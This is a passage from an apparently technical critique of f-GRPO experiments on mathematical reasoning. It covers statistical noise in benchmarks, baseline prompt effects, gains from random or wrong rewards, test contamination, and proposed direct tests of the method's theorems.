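The competition tests are too small to separate methods this close together. AIME25 has 30 problems, and each is answered 16 times, for a total of 480 answers. In the first table, the Hellinger version scores 5.4%, or 26 correct answers, and GRPO scores 3.1%, or 15. Random variation in the answers alone gives this difference a standard error of up to 1.3 points, so the 2.3-point lead is not clearly more than chance.

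These 11 answers strongly affect the other summary that Haldar and colleagues use. It rescales each test so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100, then averages the five tests. On AIME25 the worst and best methods are about three percentage points apart, so one extra correct answer out of 480 adds 1.3 points to a method's overall score. With the 1.5B model trained on LIMR, all six versions of f-GRPO beat GRPO's overall score of 74. Without AIME25, GRPO would score 86, and only the Pearson version would beat it.

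The 36 comparisons are also not fully independent. All six versions of f-GRPO for a given model and training set are compared with the same GRPO run, so if that run scores unusually high or low by chance, all six comparisons shift. This may have happened on AMC23 with the 7B model, where every version of f-GRPO trails GRPO by 0.8 to 4.5 points after training on GSM8K but leads it by 0.8 to 4.4 points after training on OpenRS.

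### Variation between training runs

Averaging repeated evaluations is a simple remedy for evaluation noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation of a single evaluation was 5 to 15 percentage points, and it was worst on AIME24 and AMC23. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. The f-GRPO experiments meet that standard, with 16 answers per problem.

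Repeated answers from one trained model do not measure how much results would vary if the model were trained again. Haldar and colleagues report one score for each method, model and training set, and do not report how scores vary across training seeds.

Other experiments suggest how large that spread might be. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models and at most about 0.5 for 32B models. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds to train a 3B Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with 125.

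Some training is much less stable. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents trained a 4B Qwen model, and most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points. On mathematics, the final models from one agent varied by 5.6 points and those from another by only 0.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model three times, changing only the seed, and the results varied more than they did under any change of data or recipe in the study. Both that study and Haldar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

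f-GRPO's average lead of 0.8 points on MATH500 is thus about as large as one standard deviation between ordinary training runs. The lead is more convincing than any single comparison because it recurs across six pairings of model and training set. The rankings of individual divergences deserve much less trust.

### Why a better score is weak evidence for the theorem

The exact theory doesn't predict that f-GRPO will beat GRPO in these experiments. With right-or-wrong rewards, one exact f-GRPO update raises the success rate to 100% on every prompt that the old policy sometimes solves. Exact GRPO should do almost as well at $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in these runs. With the usual KL penalty, each update multiplies the reference odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Even with the penalty in the original GRPO, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives a success rate above 99%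 for large groups.

Both predictions are about the training prompts after exact updates. The tests measure performance on new prompts after a limited number of approximate steps that use four responses per group. A score of 81% on GSM8K's test questions is therefore consistent with the predicted 100%, but a one-point lead isn't evidence for it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the choice of divergence, because the six losses are almost the same initially. Training begins at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero. There, five of the six losses have gradients that differ only in overall size, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels that difference. The KL version differs by giving wrong responses 37% as much weight relative to correct ones.

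The losses also become different from one another only slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a correct response that has become 20 times as likely has an implicit reward of only 0.3. Its weight in the gradient is still between 74% and 100% of its starting value, depending on the divergence. Much of the spread among the six versions, such as the range from 40.9% to 45.2% on AMC23 in the first table, is therefore probably noise between runs.

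If f-GRPO's small lead is real, it may come from having no separate KL penalty, a simpler explanation than divergence estimation. The GRPO runs include this penalty. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of its weight, $\beta$, generally gave better models. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now lists a default of zero for $\beta$ because several studies found the penalty unnecessary. Running GRPO without the penalty would show how much of f-GRPO's lead remains.

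### Low starting scores

The gains over the untrained model are much larger, but part of them probably comes from how Haldar and colleagues tested that model. They report a score of 23.2% on MATH500 for the untrained 7B model, while *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 49.4% for the same model.

The prompt format can make this much difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template. Haldar and colleagues also used a chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most underreported the starting model's accuracy. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when both were evaluated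 properly.

Simple prompts can match the gains from training. Shao and colleagues made the untrained 1.5B model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 60.6% after GRPO training on LIMR and 61.2–61.9% after f-GRPO. The evaluations differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gain of 35 points over a low baseline doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned new mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even an irrelevant prompt raised the 7B model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

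A low starting score makes the untrained model's score a weaker baseline for claims about improvement over the reference policy. It doesn't bias the comparison between GRPO and f-GRPO, because both start from the same model.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues also changed the reward itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of problems and measured the change on MATH-500.

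| A response earned 1 if | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | +29.1 |
| Its answer matched the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Its answer matched a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | +21.4 |
| It put some answer in a box | +13.8 |

The random-reward model ended at about 71% on MATH-500. The 7B models that Haldar and colleagues trained with f-GRPO on LIMR scored 68.7–69.5%, although the prompts and training problems differed.

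By the theory of noisy verifiers, rewarding answers by coin flip should have no effect on average, because the two error rates add up to one. Rewarding wrong labels should do harm, because an exact update makes the correct answer to a training prompt less likely if the model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes the rewarded wrong one. Yet training with the wrong labels raised accuracy on the test problems by 24 points.

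Test scores can rise even when the reward favors wrong answers, so a higher score after f-GRPO training can't confirm that the theorem's mechanism produced it. This doesn't refute the theorems, which describe the training reward and treat each prompt separately. In a network with shared parameters, training on wrong answers can strengthen a general behavior that helps on other problems.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test new methods on several model families, but all the f-GRPO experiments use Qwen models.

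### Competing explanations

#### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping makes random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to do. If a token has probability 0.9, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, so an upper limit of 1.2 never blocks an increase, while the lower limit of 0.8 can block a decrease. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the decreases, so a likely token tends to become more likely.

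For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the measured gain.

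Experiments that acted directly on the habit support part of this account. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores. Rewarding boxed answers no longer helped the 7B model when answers with Python were excluded from the reward. But rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still helped under the same restriction, so other habits must matter too. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one of them.

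Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the role of clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their repeated runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That calculation is less decisive than it looks because, with random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly noise that cancels over time, while a consistent bias adds up. If the noise is independent from step to step, a bias 17 times smaller than the noise at each step will match it in total after about 300 steps, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Shao and colleagues saw no robust gain in theirs, but found that performance in individual runs could rise or fall by chance.

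#### Memorised tests

Another explanation is that the models saw the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with spurious rewards improved accuracy only marginally on the newer LiveMathBench, and that the same questions improved whichever reward the trainer used.

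AIME25 is a useful test because its questions are newer than the models' training data. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Of the five f-GRPO tests, only AIME25 is certainly too new for Qwen2.5-Math to have memorised, but it has just 30 problems.

Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because these rewards helped a Llama model distilled from a stronger model but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. But they describe its base and teacher models as also contaminated on MATH500, so its gain doesn't rule out memorisation.

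#### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think strong models benefit most. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct responses would have received in total under accurate rewards, minus what they actually receive. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct, the average damage is

$$\frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}.$$

This falls as a model gets better than 50%, and Chen and colleagues infer that strong models are more likely to improve.

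But the formula equals the full advantage that accurate rewards would have given correct responses, because random rewards give them zero advantage on average, however many there are. The damage is small for strong models because even accurate rewards would have provided little signal, and it is equally small for models that almost always fail. This may help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

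*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour if the starting model can already produce it from the information in the prompt. In its experiments, a version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

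Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse.

### How to test the theorems directly

A direct test of the theorems would measure the quantities they describe, in settings where their predictions differ. The table gives these predictions for exact updates on one prompt with right-or-wrong rewards.

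| Measurement | GRPO with the usual KL penalty | f-GRPO with the KL link |
|---|---|---|
| Success at $\beta = 0.1$ | Over 99.9%, unless the reference almost never succeeds | 100% after one update |
| Success at $\beta = 1$, from 10% | 76%, then 53%, settling at 45% | 100% after one update |
| Probabilities of different correct responses | All grow by the same factor | All end up equal, so rare ones grow more |

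A trainer could measure success on each training prompt by choosing prompts that the reference policy sometimes solves and drawing fresh samples for each of them after every update. With 64 samples per prompt, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the trainer should compare the number of apparent declines with the number expected from sampling noise.

**Probability ratios.** The trainer could also keep a fixed set of responses from the reference policy and compute their probabilities under each new policy, which needs no new sampling. Among correct responses, a plot of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ against $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ should be flat for exact GRPO and have a slope of −1 for exact f-GRPO with the KL link. The formula in Haldar and colleagues' theorem predicts a flat line for f-GRPO too, so the plot could also show whether that formula describes real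 training.

Graded rewards would make it possible to test whether updates upweight above-average responses. With only two reward levels, exact KL-penalised updates do so automatically. The most informative responses are those with rewards slightly above the average, like B in the toy case, because the theorem's formula for f-GRPO and the exact minimiser give different results for them.

The KL divergence from the reference policy shows how close training comes to an exact update. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 25% to 100% requires a divergence of at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the measured divergence is 0.1, the policy is still far from the one in the theorem. Comparing GRPO and f-GRPO at equal divergence would also show whether their gains differ only because one moves further from the reference.

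If the infinite-group theory describes training, the measurements should approach its predictions as groups grow from 4 responses to 16 and 64. The two methods' predicted success rates are too similar to distinguish at $\beta = 0.1$, but increasing $\beta$ to 1 would separate them.

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true lead of 0.8 points four times out of five would take about 25 training runs per method at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would take about six. The experiment also needs GRPO without a KL penalty, a run with random rewards, a model from another family, and test problems newer than the models.

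Some experiments in earlier sections measured parts of this. Mroueh tracked success on individual prompts, Qi and colleagues checked training accuracy on solvable problems, and Suk and Duan recorded the alignment of GRPO's updates. None of these experiments tested f-GRPO, whose results on mathematics are only test scores.
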